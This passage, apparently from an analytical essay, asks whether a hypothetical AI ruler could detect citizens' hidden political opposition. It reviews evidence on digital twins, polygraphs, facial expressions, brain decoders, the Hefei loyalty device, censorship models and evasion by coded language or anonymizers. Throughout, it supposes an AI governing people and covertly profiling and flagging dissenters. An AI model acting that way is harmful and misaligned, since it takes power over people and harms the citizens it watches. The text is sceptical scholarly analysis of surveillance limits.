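All these studies build twins from what people chose to tell researchers, then score them against the same people's other answers. If someone gave researchers her public answer instead of her private one, these studies would score her twin as correct for repeating the public answer and incorrect for predicting the private one. Tests based on public profiles have the same problem.

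The retest doesn't reveal falsified answers, because it measures whether people answer consistently, and a careful falsifier gives the same false answers both times. A twin could therefore model someone's public preference very well, and a ruler would still learn nothing from it that he couldn't have learned by asking her. She may let something slip during a two-hour interview, such as a bitter remark about prices. But she decides what to talk about, and Park and colleagues' twins relied mainly on the content of the interviews.

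Twins seem to do worse when people have a reason to pretend. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes and on outcomes where some answers were more socially acceptable than others. The twins also appeared to favor the acceptable answers more than the people did. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes the same tendency in simulated survey respondents. An AI ruler that relied on twins could therefore overestimate its support, both because citizens flatter it and because their twins give more acceptable answers than they do.

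A model can easily be told to answer as the person would in a secret ballot, but its answer may not be right. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) tried a survey technique that makes people less inclined to give approved answers, and warns against expecting it to affect language models in the same way. If a twin becomes more critical of the ruler when told that nobody is listening, it may only be reproducing a common idea of how people behave in private.

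### Testing public answers against private ones

To test whether twins can predict the private attitudes that people falsify in public, researchers would need to know how people answer both when they feel observed and when they trust that they are anonymous. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2021) surveyed students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on sensitive subjects such as reparations for slavery and the removal of Confederate statues. Students were randomly assigned to a version that promised complete anonymity or one that hinted that other students might see their answers together with their names.

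The students who expected an audience gave answers 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view more acceptable on campus. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals, so the gap between the two groups was 1.5 times as large in private as in public. In *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a university summary of the version published in 2024, Orlando says public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than private ones.

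Part of the information was lost because people shifted their public answers by different amounts. If everyone added 2 points to their real answer on a scale from 0 to 10, an observer could subtract 2 and recover it. But if liberals added nothing and conservatives added 3, a public answer of 7 might reflect a real answer of 7 or 4. A twin could help if it had enough information about the speaker to infer how much she had added.

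Braghieri also ran a version of the necessary test with students as forecasters. They saw how other students had answered in public and were rewarded for accurately predicting the average private answer. They predicted the averages fairly well, but most did not realise that the size of the shift between public and private answers depended mainly on political ideology. No published study appears to have run this test with an AI or tested forecasts about individuals.

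Two similar-sounding studies examine AI systems' own answers rather than predicting what a person would say in private. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) compares AI agents' statements in a debate with their off-the-record answers, and *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses list experiments to measure language models' beliefs.

To check a prediction about one person's anonymous answer, a researcher would have to match the answer to the person, which would break the anonymity. She could instead compare groups, without learning how any one person answered. Suppose 400 people publicly support a ruler, and an AI predicts that 100 of them would oppose him in private. The researcher gives those 100 people and the other 300 separate secret ballots, without telling them why. If 45 of the 100 and 15 of the 300 vote against the ruler, the AI has detected something that their public answers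 concealed. If 15 per cent of each group vote against him, its predictions were no better than picking names at random.

The test could also use actions instead of opinions. Fiorin's doctoral dissertation describes an experiment in which people could earn a bonus by authorising a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. They were less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to see their decision, but the difference disappeared when they came to think Donald Trump was more popular. Researchers could build twins of such people and test whether the twins predict who would accept only in private.

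A good result on an American campus would show that twins can sometimes detect people who adjust their stated opinions to avoid disapproval. It would be weaker evidence that twins can detect people who have hidden their opinions for decades to stay out of prison. Researchers might also be unable to run the test where people fear their ruler that much, because it needs a group who believe their answers are anonymous. A promise of anonymity alone may not convince them, as Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan suggests.

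## Do the body and brain reveal hidden attitudes?

People choose what to tell an interviewer, but they have less control over how much they sweat or how fast their hearts beat. A ruler might hope to learn from people's bodies the attitudes they hide in their answers. Suppose an AI ruler asks a woman whether she supports its rule. She says yes, and a sensor on her hand records a rise in sweat. To conclude that she opposes it, the AI has to infer that the sweat reflects an emotion such as fear, that she is afraid because she is lying, and that the lie hides opposition.

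Any of these inferences can be wrong. The room may be hot. She may be telling the truth but fear that the AI won't believe her. Or she may be lying because she has no opinion about the AI and wants the interview to end.

A better sensor improves only the inference from sweat to fear. Suppose everyone says yes and the AI detects fear without error, but 60 per cent of opponents and 40 per cent of supporters are afraid when they answer, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 20 per cent of citizens are opponents, learning that a citizen is afraid raises the probability that she is an opponent only from 20 to 27 per cent.

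### From faces to feelings

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence that people's faces show whether they feel anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. They cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 22 per cent of emotional episodes, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent depending on the emotion.

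An expression that people rarely make could still be strong evidence when it appears. Suppose people scowl 22 per cent of the time when they are angry. If they scowl only 2 per cent of the time when they aren't, a scowl is 11 times as likely when they are angry, which is a likelihood ratio of 11. If they scowl 20 per cent of the time when they aren't angry, perhaps because they are concentrating, the ratio is 1.1 and a scowl is almost no evidence of anger. Barrett and colleagues point out that most published studies don't report how often people make an expression when they don't feel the emotion.

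A ruler who wants to be liked would be most interested in smiles. People who are not happy can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, although many psychologists have regarded it as a sign of real happiness. Even preschool children can fake a smile. In one experiment that Barrett and colleagues describe, children received a wrapped reward that turned out to be something such as broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who gave it to them, but they often looked down, slumped their shoulders and said negative things about it.

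This experiment suggests that an observer might detect hidden feelings by watching more than the face. But the experimenters had deliberately chosen a disappointing gift, so they already knew how to interpret the slumped shoulders. If a citizen slumps during the ruler's speech, an AI can't determine from the slump alone whether she dislikes the speech or slept badly.

Software that identifies facial movements agreed with human experts more than 90 per cent of the time on clear, posed photographs, but its accuracy fell below 83 per cent on everyday images in a 2017 contest. Newer software has probably improved. But even perfect tracking would only show how people move their faces, and people often don't make the expected expression for what they feel.

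Measurements inside the body are no more consistent. When people are angry, their skin conductance, which increases with sweat, can rise, fall or stay the same. Studies have found patterns of brain activity that distinguish between emotions, but Barrett and colleagues report that the patterns differ from study to study.

They also say that this variation may depend on the situation rather than being random. A capable AI that observed the same woman in thousands of situations might therefore learn what her own expressions mean. Some evidence suggests that faces carry more information than the traditional six expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions,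 when portraying emotional states* found that actors portrayed only three of 13 kinds of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate consistency. Neither study tested people who were hiding their feelings from someone who could punish them.

To learn one woman's expressions, the AI would also need to know what she was feeling when she made them. Barrett and colleagues say that no objective measure can reliably identify an emotion, so researchers mostly rely on their own judgement or ask people what they feel. If a frightened citizen reports that the ruler's speech filled her with joy, an AI trained on her report will learn to label her expressions of fear as joy.

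### From fear to lying

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found that the fear and anxiety associated with lying affect these responses, but that honest people can feel afraid and anxious too.

The National Research Council relied on 57 polygraph studies, all about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. It concluded that polygraphs could tell lies from truth in such cases "well above chance, though well below perfection", if nobody had trained the examinees to beat the test. Across 52 sets of laboratory results, the median AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for Facebook likes, was 0.86. The Council thought that accuracy in real investigations was almost certainly lower.

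It then worked out what would happen if a government agency used a polygraph to screen 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90. If the agency set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees would also fail, so only about 1 in 200 people who failed would be a spy.

The test flags 80 per cent of the spies and 16 per cent of everyone else. If the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an index of 0.90 that catches 80 per cent of spies would also flag nearly 17 per cent of loyal employees, close to the Council's 16 per cent. With the median laboratory index of 0.86, about 2,460 loyal employees would fail.

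A stricter setting would flag only 39 loyal employees but would catch only 2 of the 10 spies. It would classify more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal would be right for 99.9 per cent.

The results differ greatly if opponents are common. Suppose a ruler gives the same test, at the setting that catches 80 per cent of opponents, to 10,000 citizens, 4,000 of whom are opponents.

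| | 10 spies in 10,000 | 4,000 opponents in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spies or opponents flagged | 8 | 3,200 |
| Loyal people flagged | 1,598 | 960 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies or opponents | 0.5% | 77% |
| Spies or opponents missed | 2 | 800 |

More than three-quarters of the people flagged in the second case are opponents, though the test is no more accurate. A ruler who punished everyone flagged would still punish 960 supporters.

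The ruler could also estimate the total number of opponents more reliably when they are common. Suppose the ruler believes the false-positive rate is 15 per cent when it is really 16. The correction formula from the section on digital traces would put opponents at 41 per cent instead of 40. In the agency, the same mistake would produce an estimate of 164 spies instead of 10.

However, both cases assume that the test works as well on political opinions as on mock crimes, and equally well on everyone. The Council cites evidence that honest members of stigmatised groups, and honest people whom others believe to be guilty, may respond the way liars are expected to. If a ruler suspects an ethnic minority of disloyalty, the test may flag many of its loyal members, and the ruler may take this as confirmation.

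Testing people twice would help only if the two tests made different mistakes. If their errors were independent, only about 256 of the agency's loyal employees and 6 or 7 of the spies would fail both. But a polygraph that frightens an honest person once will probably frighten them again. The National Research Council notes that doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but that the polygraph has no such follow-up. An agency would have to investigate everyone who failed or, in the Council's words, "stall or sacrifice the careers" of many loyal employees.

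### Lies, memories and opinions

Even a reliable lie detector would not necessarily reveal what someone thinks. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a definite answer, but the Council warns that people may not know whether they are answering truthfully when asked something as general as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. "Do you support the AI's rule?" is even harder to answer. A citizen who likes the AI's hospitals and hates its cameras could honestly say yes or no and feel uneasy about either answer. Even if the AI established that her "yes" was a lie, that wouldn't show whether she was indifferent, mildly dissatisfied or wanted a revolution.

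Some tests look for memories instead of lies. In a *concealed information test*, an examiner shows a person several similar items, such as photographs of rooms, only one of which is connected with a crime. Someone who was at the scene should respond differently to that photograph. Researchers have tried this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* distinguishes this use of fMRI from attempts to detect lying itself, in which researchers look for signs of conflict in the brain when someone suppresses the truth.

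A ruler could use a recognition test to find out whether a citizen had been inside a secret meeting place. But a police informer who had been there would recognise the room as well as a conspirator would, and a committed opponent who had never attended a meeting would not recognise it. Holding an opinion does not create a comparable memory for the test to detect. Implicit association tests are designed to measure attitudes more directly, using how quickly people sort words, but psychologists dispute what they actually measure.

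On average, brain scans of people who are deceiving differ from those of people who are not. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports that most studies found more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex when people lied or concealed knowledge, although similar experiments did not fully replicate one another's results. A difference in group averages doesn't show that a scan can identify an individual liar.

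*Lying in the Scanner* (Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2010) did test individuals. Its method detected deception with 100 per cent accuracy when people didn't try to beat it, and with 33 per cent accuracy when they used covert countermeasures. A recognition test works because one item means something to the person and the others don't. Countermeasures generally work by giving some of the other items a meaning too. For example, if the person secretly moves a toe whenever certain harmless items appear, the one she is hiding no longer stands out.

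Researchers can make such tests harder to beat. One kind uses electrodes on the scalp to record the P300, a brain wave that is larger when someone sees something meaningful. *The effect of mental countermeasures on a novel brain-based feedback concealed information test* reports that an early version was vulnerable to countermeasures, but that a redesigned version has resisted several of them. The redesign separates recognising an item from the other task the person has to do. An AI ruler could presumably improve the design further, which would give it better evidence of what a citizen recognises but no direct evidence of what she thinks.

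AI can also look for lies in language. People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, and language models trained on labelled examples have done better than people in experiments. The labels are usually reliable because the experimenters told the participants when to lie. But participants who invent a story have to make up details, which may contain clues, while someone who hides her politics may only have to repeat what everybody around her says. If a ruler's supporters and opponents all say "I support the ruler", no model can tell them apart by the text alone.

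### Decoding words from the brain

A ruler might hope to avoid these problems by reading people's thoughts. In 2023, the neuroscientist Jerry Tang and three co-authors published a decoder that uses fMRI to produce text with roughly the meaning of a story that someone is hearing or imagining. It learns how one person's brain responds to language. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre points out that each of the study's three participants listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, and that the results were still not always accurate.

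Doctrow explains in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* that the decoder worked only for the person whose brain it had been trained on, and that the training required that person's cooperation. Even after training, people could prevent the decoder from reproducing the story they were hearing by naming animals in their heads or telling themselves a different story. A ruler who forced someone into a scanner could not easily make them pay attention.

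Electrodes inside the brain record much more detailed signals. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with severe speech impairments caused by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement. Devices of this kind usually decode *attempted speech*, the words that someone physically tries to say. Kunz and colleagues also decoded *inner speech*, the words that people only imagine saying.

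The two produced similar patterns of activity, but the patterns were weaker for inner speech. When participants imagined sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder's word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) was between 14 and 33 per cent. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the error rate for two participants ranged from 26 to 54 per cent. At those rates, the decoder could easily miss the "not" in "I do not want the ruler gone".

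The participants in those tests were trying to be understood. To test whether the electrodes could also pick up private thoughts, the researchers gave people tasks that might lead them to talk to themselves. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows before moving a joystick in the same directions. The researchers could infer the directions from her brain activity better than chance, but not when she had to remember only one arrow or a line drawing. She was probably repeating the directions in her head. When two other participants silently counted shapes on a screen, the decoder's numbers tended to rise as they counted.

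The results were much worse for freer thoughts. When the researchers asked participants to think about things like a favourite film quote, the decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds. But Kunz and colleagues describe most of the sentences as "largely gibberish" and did not publish them, because they could not tell whether the sentences reflected what participants had been thinking.

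Decoding someone's words is also different from decoding her opinions. A woman may dislike a ruler for years but never put this into words while a device is recording her, and she can recite a loyal slogan in her head as easily as Tang's participants named animals. But inner speech has no audience unless someone is decoding it. If a reliable decoder picked up silent curses from a woman who was praising the ruler aloud, most people would take the curses as better evidence of her private preference. A future decoder could therefore reveal some falsifiers, especially those who didn't know about it, though it would reveal little if it recorded only slogans or shopping lists.

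Kunz and colleagues also tested ways to protect users' privacy. They trained a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech, and they designed a mental password for people who prefer to communicate by inner speech. The New York Times (2025) reports that one participant imagined saying "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang" to start the decoder, which recognised the phrase with 98.75 per cent accuracy. These safeguards stop a device from broadcasting its user's thoughts by accident, but they would not protect the user from a ruler who controlled the device and had no reason to include a password unless the law required it.

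Few people will agree to brain surgery to let a ruler check their loyalty, and decoding from outside the skull is much harder. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025) combined recordings from 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. The recordings came from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The system outperformed earlier methods and kept improving with more data, which suggests that a ruler with recordings from millions of people could do better still. However, it decoded words that people were seeing or hearing, not words they had thought of themselves.

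*Brain-CLIPLM* describes a system that first extracts a few key words from EEG and then has a language model turn them into a sentence. This works better than decoding the whole sentence at once, but the system can recover sentences only from a fixed set of candidates. That would be risky in a loyalty test, because a system given only "I support the ruler" and "I oppose the ruler" would have to pick one even if the citizen was thinking about something else. And because a language model writes the sentence, a fluent result doesn't show that the brain signal was clear.

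### A "loyalty test" in Hefei

Around 1 July 2022, the anniversary of the Chinese Communist Party's founding, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center announced a device that came close to a test of political loyalty. The institute's description, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty of ruling party members*, says the equipment combines readings of facial expressions, EEG and skin conductivity. The institute said the device was meant to measure people's "concentration, recognition and mastery" of ideological and political education, partly so that organisers could improve their lessons.

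The press mostly reported this as a test of loyalty, as in The Independent's *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty*. Radio Free Asia also says that the device was supposed to measure how far people feel grateful to the Party, obey it and follow its lead. But Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty* quotes the video as saying that the system would "further solidify" members' determination to do these things. On that wording, the lessons are meant to produce gratitude, and the device measures how well members pay attention to them.

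Attention to the lessons would be a poor measure of loyalty. An opponent who fears the test may concentrate hard, and a loyal member who has heard them before may be bored.

The institute offered little evidence that the device could measure either. In its video, a researcher sat in front of a screen, took a test and received a score. According to Asia Financial, which cites a report in The Times, the 43 Party members monitored in the study were on the institute's own research team. Radio Free Asia's account gives no error rate and doesn't mention the researchers checking the scores against an independent measure of loyalty.

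The post soon disappeared from the social media site Weibo after a public outcry in which some commenters called the idea "high-tech brainwashing". A sociologist in the province told Radio Free Asia that the institute had been using the technology to measure the loyalty of Party members and officials, but the outlet could not reach the institute for comment. The monitoring of the 43 researchers is the only use reported in any detail.

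To test the device, the researchers would have needed to compare the scores of known supporters and known opponents, but the 43 Party members on their own team probably included no known opponents.

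## What happens when people know they are being read?

A Party member who learned that the Hefei device rewarded concentration could concentrate, whatever she thought of the lesson. Other citizens can likewise change their habits once they learn which ones a ruler treats as signs of disloyalty. As people adjust their behavior because of the consequences, a model trained on how they used to behave becomes less accurate.

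The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) applies this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to surveillance. If the authorities watch for certain keywords, movements or friendships, people learn to avoid them by using coded language or leaving their phones at home. The regularity may not collapse completely, because people can avoid a sign only if they know or guess that it matters, and will do so only if the trouble it brings is worse than giving it up. Someone who would cancel a magazine subscription to avoid suspicion might still refuse to cut off a brother.

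Suppose 40 per cent of a population privately oppose their ruler, and nobody changes their mind for four years. In the first year, the ruler's AI finds that 60 per cent of opponents read certain magazines, compared with 10 per cent of supporters. Readers of these magazines then begin to lose promotions, and each year more opponents stop reading them. Supporters keep reading them at the same rate. The AI estimates opposition with the correction formula from the section on digital traces, but keeps using the rates from the first year.

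| Year | Opponents who read the magazines | All citizens who read them | AI's estimate of opposition | True opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 40% | 22% | 24% | 40% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 12% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | 4% | 40% |

The ruler would think he had won over nine-tenths of his opponents. If he had opened new hospitals in the second year, he might well credit the hospitals.

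The AI could correct the estimate by measuring the rates again. With the fourth year's rates, the formula gives (12 − 10) ÷ (15 − 10), or 40 per cent. But the estimate is now more sensitive to errors in these rates. If the AI used 11 per cent instead of 10 for the share of supporters who read the magazines, it would put opposition at 25 per cent. In the first year, the same error would have moved the estimate only from 40 to 39 per cent.

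People may hide their feelings to avoid unwanted help as well as punishment. If an AI sent an adviser to every household that seemed unhappy, people who disliked advisers would learn to seem cheerful.

### What repression does to the data

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that the more a state represses its citizens, the less their public statements reveal, and the worse an AI trained on those statements performs. He calls this the "authoritarian data problem". Purdue University, where Yang works, says the paper is forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

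Yang tested the argument on censorship in China. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) describes an early draft of this work in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, so the test came close to what real censors do. A leading Chinese internet company also developed and sells such a system, which Cao, Li and Yue (2025) study in *AI-tocracy*.

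Yang found that the AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression earlier. Its accuracy fell further during political crises. According to the abstract of the 2023 draft, "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma", this is because people reveal their true preferences at such times (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, 2023). A model trained on years of minor complaints is poorly prepared for thousands of people telling the leader to resign.

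It is doubtful that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. Kuran describes latecomers to a revolution who claim to have supported it all along, so some of what people write during an uprising may be feigned support for it. Yang's result doesn't depend on whether people are sincere, because the model will do badly whenever they start writing things unlike its training data.

According to Farrell, giving the model more censored data barely improved it. More data helps when a kind of statement is rare, but not when it is absent. If a certain complaint appears once in 100,000 posts, 10 million posts will contain about 100 examples and 100 million will contain about 1,000. If everyone has learned not to make it, both collections will contain none.

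The model did become significantly more accurate when Yang added posts by Chinese-language Twitter users, who were discussing similar subjects without the same censorship. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue more broadly in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies are valuable to AI that authoritarian governments use for repression.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, thinks foreign data are less useful. He points out that people on Weibo often write in coded language, which may not resemble anything on Western platforms. He also cites simulations in which outside data did not make up for the bias in domestic data. His account is compatible with Yang's, because foreign posts could improve a model substantially and still leave it worse than one trained on candid posts from China. Law advises Chinese citizens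 on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't collect examples of coded dissent, but if Yang is right, their plain posts may be useful to censors too.

An AI that ruled the whole world would have no freer country to collect data from. It could use what people wrote before it took power, but that writing would not be about life under its rule.

Yang's experiment measures how well AI detects politically sensitive posts, not private attitudes. A loyal official who asks whether a banned rumour is true has written a sensitive post. A model could find every such post on Weibo and still miss an opponent who writes only tributes to the leader.

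Even so, the problem has the same cause in both tasks, since each needs examples of people speaking candidly. It is probably worse for attitude inference, because a human censor can read a post and label it as sensitive or not for the model to learn from, but nobody can tell from reading a tribute whether its author meant it. A large language model trained on text from many countries might need fewer local examples than the kind of model Yang studied. That would help it recognise unfamiliar criticism, but would not help much with an opponent who only ever writes praise.

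### The calibration dilemma

A government that uses AI to look for opponents must decide how much evidence it needs to flag someone. A low threshold catches more opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may become hostile as a result, while a high threshold flags fewer of them but misses real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". They argue that it makes China's government alternate between the two errors, tightening its controls around sensitive moments and abruptly loosening them after a backlash.

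Their main example is the Health Code, which gave people a green, yellow or red status during the COVID-19 pandemic and could stop them from travelling or leaving home. It sent some people into quarantine by mistake. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against the restrictions spread across China that November, and the government lifted many of the restrictions in December.

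However, the Health Code was supposed to track infection risk, and officials in Henan deliberately misused it. The episode shows how much anger arbitrary controls can cause, but it is weaker evidence about the limits of predicting who is disloyal.

Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that better AI cannot remove the dilemma. One reason is that dissidents are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct detections, a problem they say no amount of processing power can fix. If 10 people in a million are real threats, a system that is right about 99 per cent of people will flag roughly 10,000 innocent ones. The National Research Council described the same problem in a hypothetical screening for spies.

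Rarity makes the task hard but not impossible, because a better system could have a lower error rate than this arithmetic assumes. If the AI wrongly flagged 1 innocent person in 100,000, it would flag about 10 innocent people in the million, and the police could easily investigate 20 names. The government would still have to set a threshold, but the exact level would matter little.

Whether an AI could ever become that accurate depends on how much dissidents differ from everyone else in ways it can observe. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument about adaptation is stronger here. If people keep changing their behaviour to avoid detection, the AI is always learning from habits they have already dropped. If dissidents manage to behave just like supporters, no threshold will separate the two groups. Their conclusion that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" therefore depends on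 an assumption about how well people adapt, which can't be established by mathematics.

They also argue that officials distort the data. Local officials hide unrest when the leadership wants stability and exaggerate threats when it wants vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how reliable the systems are. An AI ruler could avoid some of this by collecting its own data, but the problem would return if it judged its local administrators, human or artificial, by how contented their districts appeared.

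The dilemma arises mainly when an AI tries to identify individuals. If it only estimates its overall support, it doesn't have to flag anyone, so it doesn't have to choose between punishing the innocent and missing the guilty.

But adaptation can harm an estimate of mass support as much as it harms a search for dissidents. The estimate in the table fell from 40 to 4 per cent, and observing more people would not have prevented this.

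Lian's emphasis seems to have shifted since. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (October 2026), he grants that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, according to the summary on the Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* page. He argues that the limit is enforcement, because a ruler still depends on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. That limit matters little to a ruler who only wants to know whether he is popular.

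### Does belief in an all-seeing AI make people hide more?

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a round prison, the panopticon, in which a single guard could look into any cell at any time. Prisoners who never knew whether he was looking would have to behave as if he were. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI surveillance works in much the same way, because citizens who believe it covers everything censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor.

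The paper calls this the "panopticon bluff" and points out that it leaves the ruler knowing less about how discontented people are, because the obedience it produces is partly preference falsification. On this account, a government that boasts about its AI's ability to read people makes them harder to read. The same would be true of an AI ruler that described its abilities honestly.

Kuran's theory suggests that this effect could reverse. In the earlier example, praising the government was worth 2 to an opponent (5 units of reputation minus 3 of integrity) and criticising it was worth 1. Now suppose there is a probability *p* that the AI will see through her and treat her as it would an open critic. The value of praising becomes

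5(1 − p) + 1p − 3 = 2 − 4p

This is less than 1 whenever *p* is above a quarter, so if she thinks the AI has more than a one-in-four chance of detecting her, she might as well say what she believes.

In practice, she may go on pretending to satisfy her neighbours, who can't see through her, or because the ruler punishes public criticism much more harshly than private disloyalty. She may also think the AI judges her by her behaviour, which would give her reason to manage more of it. The bluff is therefore most likely to increase falsification when people believe that an AI watches everything they do but could still be fooled.

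Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan provides some evidence that reminding people of surveillance silences them. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa reports that the whole effect came from people who followed international media. If they are also more critical than average, their silence makes the population look more contented than it is.

The distortion from one reminder would be small. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people follow foreign media, and 120 of them are critics. Of the 800 who don't, 240 are critics. If 12 critics who follow foreign media stop answering, measured opposition falls only from 36 to 35 per cent. Years of living under an AI that reads everything might have a much larger effect, but a short survey experiment can't measure it.

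People also hide their opinions from one another. Wang, Carpenetti and colleagues (2026), in *Silence and Noise*, surveyed 390 social media users about the difference between what they believed and what they posted, and interviewed 20. Users with larger audiences who posted less often and felt less support were less likely to express their opinions. When users did express an opinion, they often adjusted it towards what they thought the group believed. An AI reading the posts would therefore miss some people and misjudge others. The study relies on self-reports and can't establish that large audiences cause the silence.

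Hidden discontent can also handicap a ruler's opponents. *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which a sufficiently repressive regime leaves both the dictator and the opposition unsure how popular the dictator is. An AI that could infer people's real views, and told only the ruler, would give him an advantage because the opposition would remain unsure.

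### How well can people evade AI?

*How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 526 Weibo users about how they censored themselves and got around the censors. Law describes some of the methods Chinese users have invented, including puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. During the protests of November 2022, people held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without containing anything to censor.

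Law takes this as a sign that people can still get around automated censorship, and says that platforms still need human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Another of his examples shows that this advantage can be brief. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about "immortality", but the message never arrived.

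Coded criticism has to be clear enough for other people to understand, so an AI that followed a conversation as well as its participants could understand it too. But much of this evidence concerns people who want to communicate their opposition. A falsifier who only wants to stay out of trouble can repeat the official line, which contains no hidden message for the AI to decipher.

People who know they are being read have difficulty telling what gives them away. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports a survey in which 240 Americans judged what a language model could infer about the author of a short text. They did little better than chance. When they rewrote texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common strategy and the least effective. That makes sense, since someone who changes "I waited ages at the hook turn" to "the hook turn took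 forever" has still told the model that she lives in Melbourne. The survey covered personal attributes, so it doesn't directly show how well people hide political attitudes.

ChatGPT did better than the participants at rewriting the texts. Staab and colleagues, who had earlier measured how well models infer such details, developed a more systematic defence in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024). One language model tries to infer the author's attributes from a text, and another rewrites the text to remove the clues it used. The two steps can be repeated on the new version. A tool like this could help writers hide clues they would never have noticed.

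The defence has limits under an AI ruler. It tests a text against one model, and a more capable model might still find signs of disloyalty. It applies only to the writer's new texts, not to her earlier writing or to records of where she has been. She would also need a rewriting tool that the ruler didn't control, because a tool must detect signs of disloyalty to remove them.

People change how they present themselves to AI even when they have no political opinion to hide. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) compared how people behaved when they thought an AI or a human was assessing them, for example for a job. Across a dozen studies with more than 13,000 participants, people assessed by AI emphasised their analytical qualities and played down their intuition and emotions. They did so because they believed AI values analysis more, and the effect weakened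 when the researchers challenged that belief.

If citizens behaved this way towards an AI ruler, both supporters and opponents would distort their signals. An angry opponent might present her complaints as mild suggestions, while a supporter might hide her enthusiasm because she thought the AI would find it irrational. The two would look more alike, even though neither had lied about which side she was on. The AI would also have to work out what each of them thought it wanted to see. Participants in the experiments knew they were being assessed and had a reason to do well, so the results are weaker evidence about people whom an AI observes all day without a specific test.

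### Signals that nobody can control at once

People who know they are being read can watch their words, but it is much harder to control their words, friendships, purchases, sleep, tone of voice and walking route all at once for years. A far more capable observer could therefore get around much of their caution by combining these signals. *Your Stance is Exposed!* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) shows this on a modest scale. Its method inferred Twitter users' positions on several topics from the accounts they followed and the posts they liked, about as well as earlier methods did from what the users wrote. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best.

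The earlier example of 50 unrelated habits, each 1.2 times as common among the 5 per cent who were opponents, shows how much an opponent would have to hide. If she disguises 30 of them so well that they carry no information, the other 20 still give a likelihood ratio of 1.2^20, or about 38, and a 67 per cent probability that she is an opponent. She has to disguise 40 to bring the probability down to 25 per cent.

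She can hide better by overcompensating. Suppose she replaces 30 of the habits with loyal ones, each of which divides the odds that she is an opponent by 1.2, while the remaining 20 still reveal her opposition. An AI that treated all 50 as sincere would put the probability that she is an opponent below 1 per cent. A more sophisticated AI might detect that her loyal habits were all easy to fake, and give them less weight.

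To do this, the AI would need up-to-date measurements of which signals people were managing and how well. Those measurements require a continuing supply of ground truth, including some falsifiers whose private attitudes are known by other means. Without it, the AI could track every change in behaviour and still be unable to distinguish opponents who had become better at hiding their views from those who had changed their minds.

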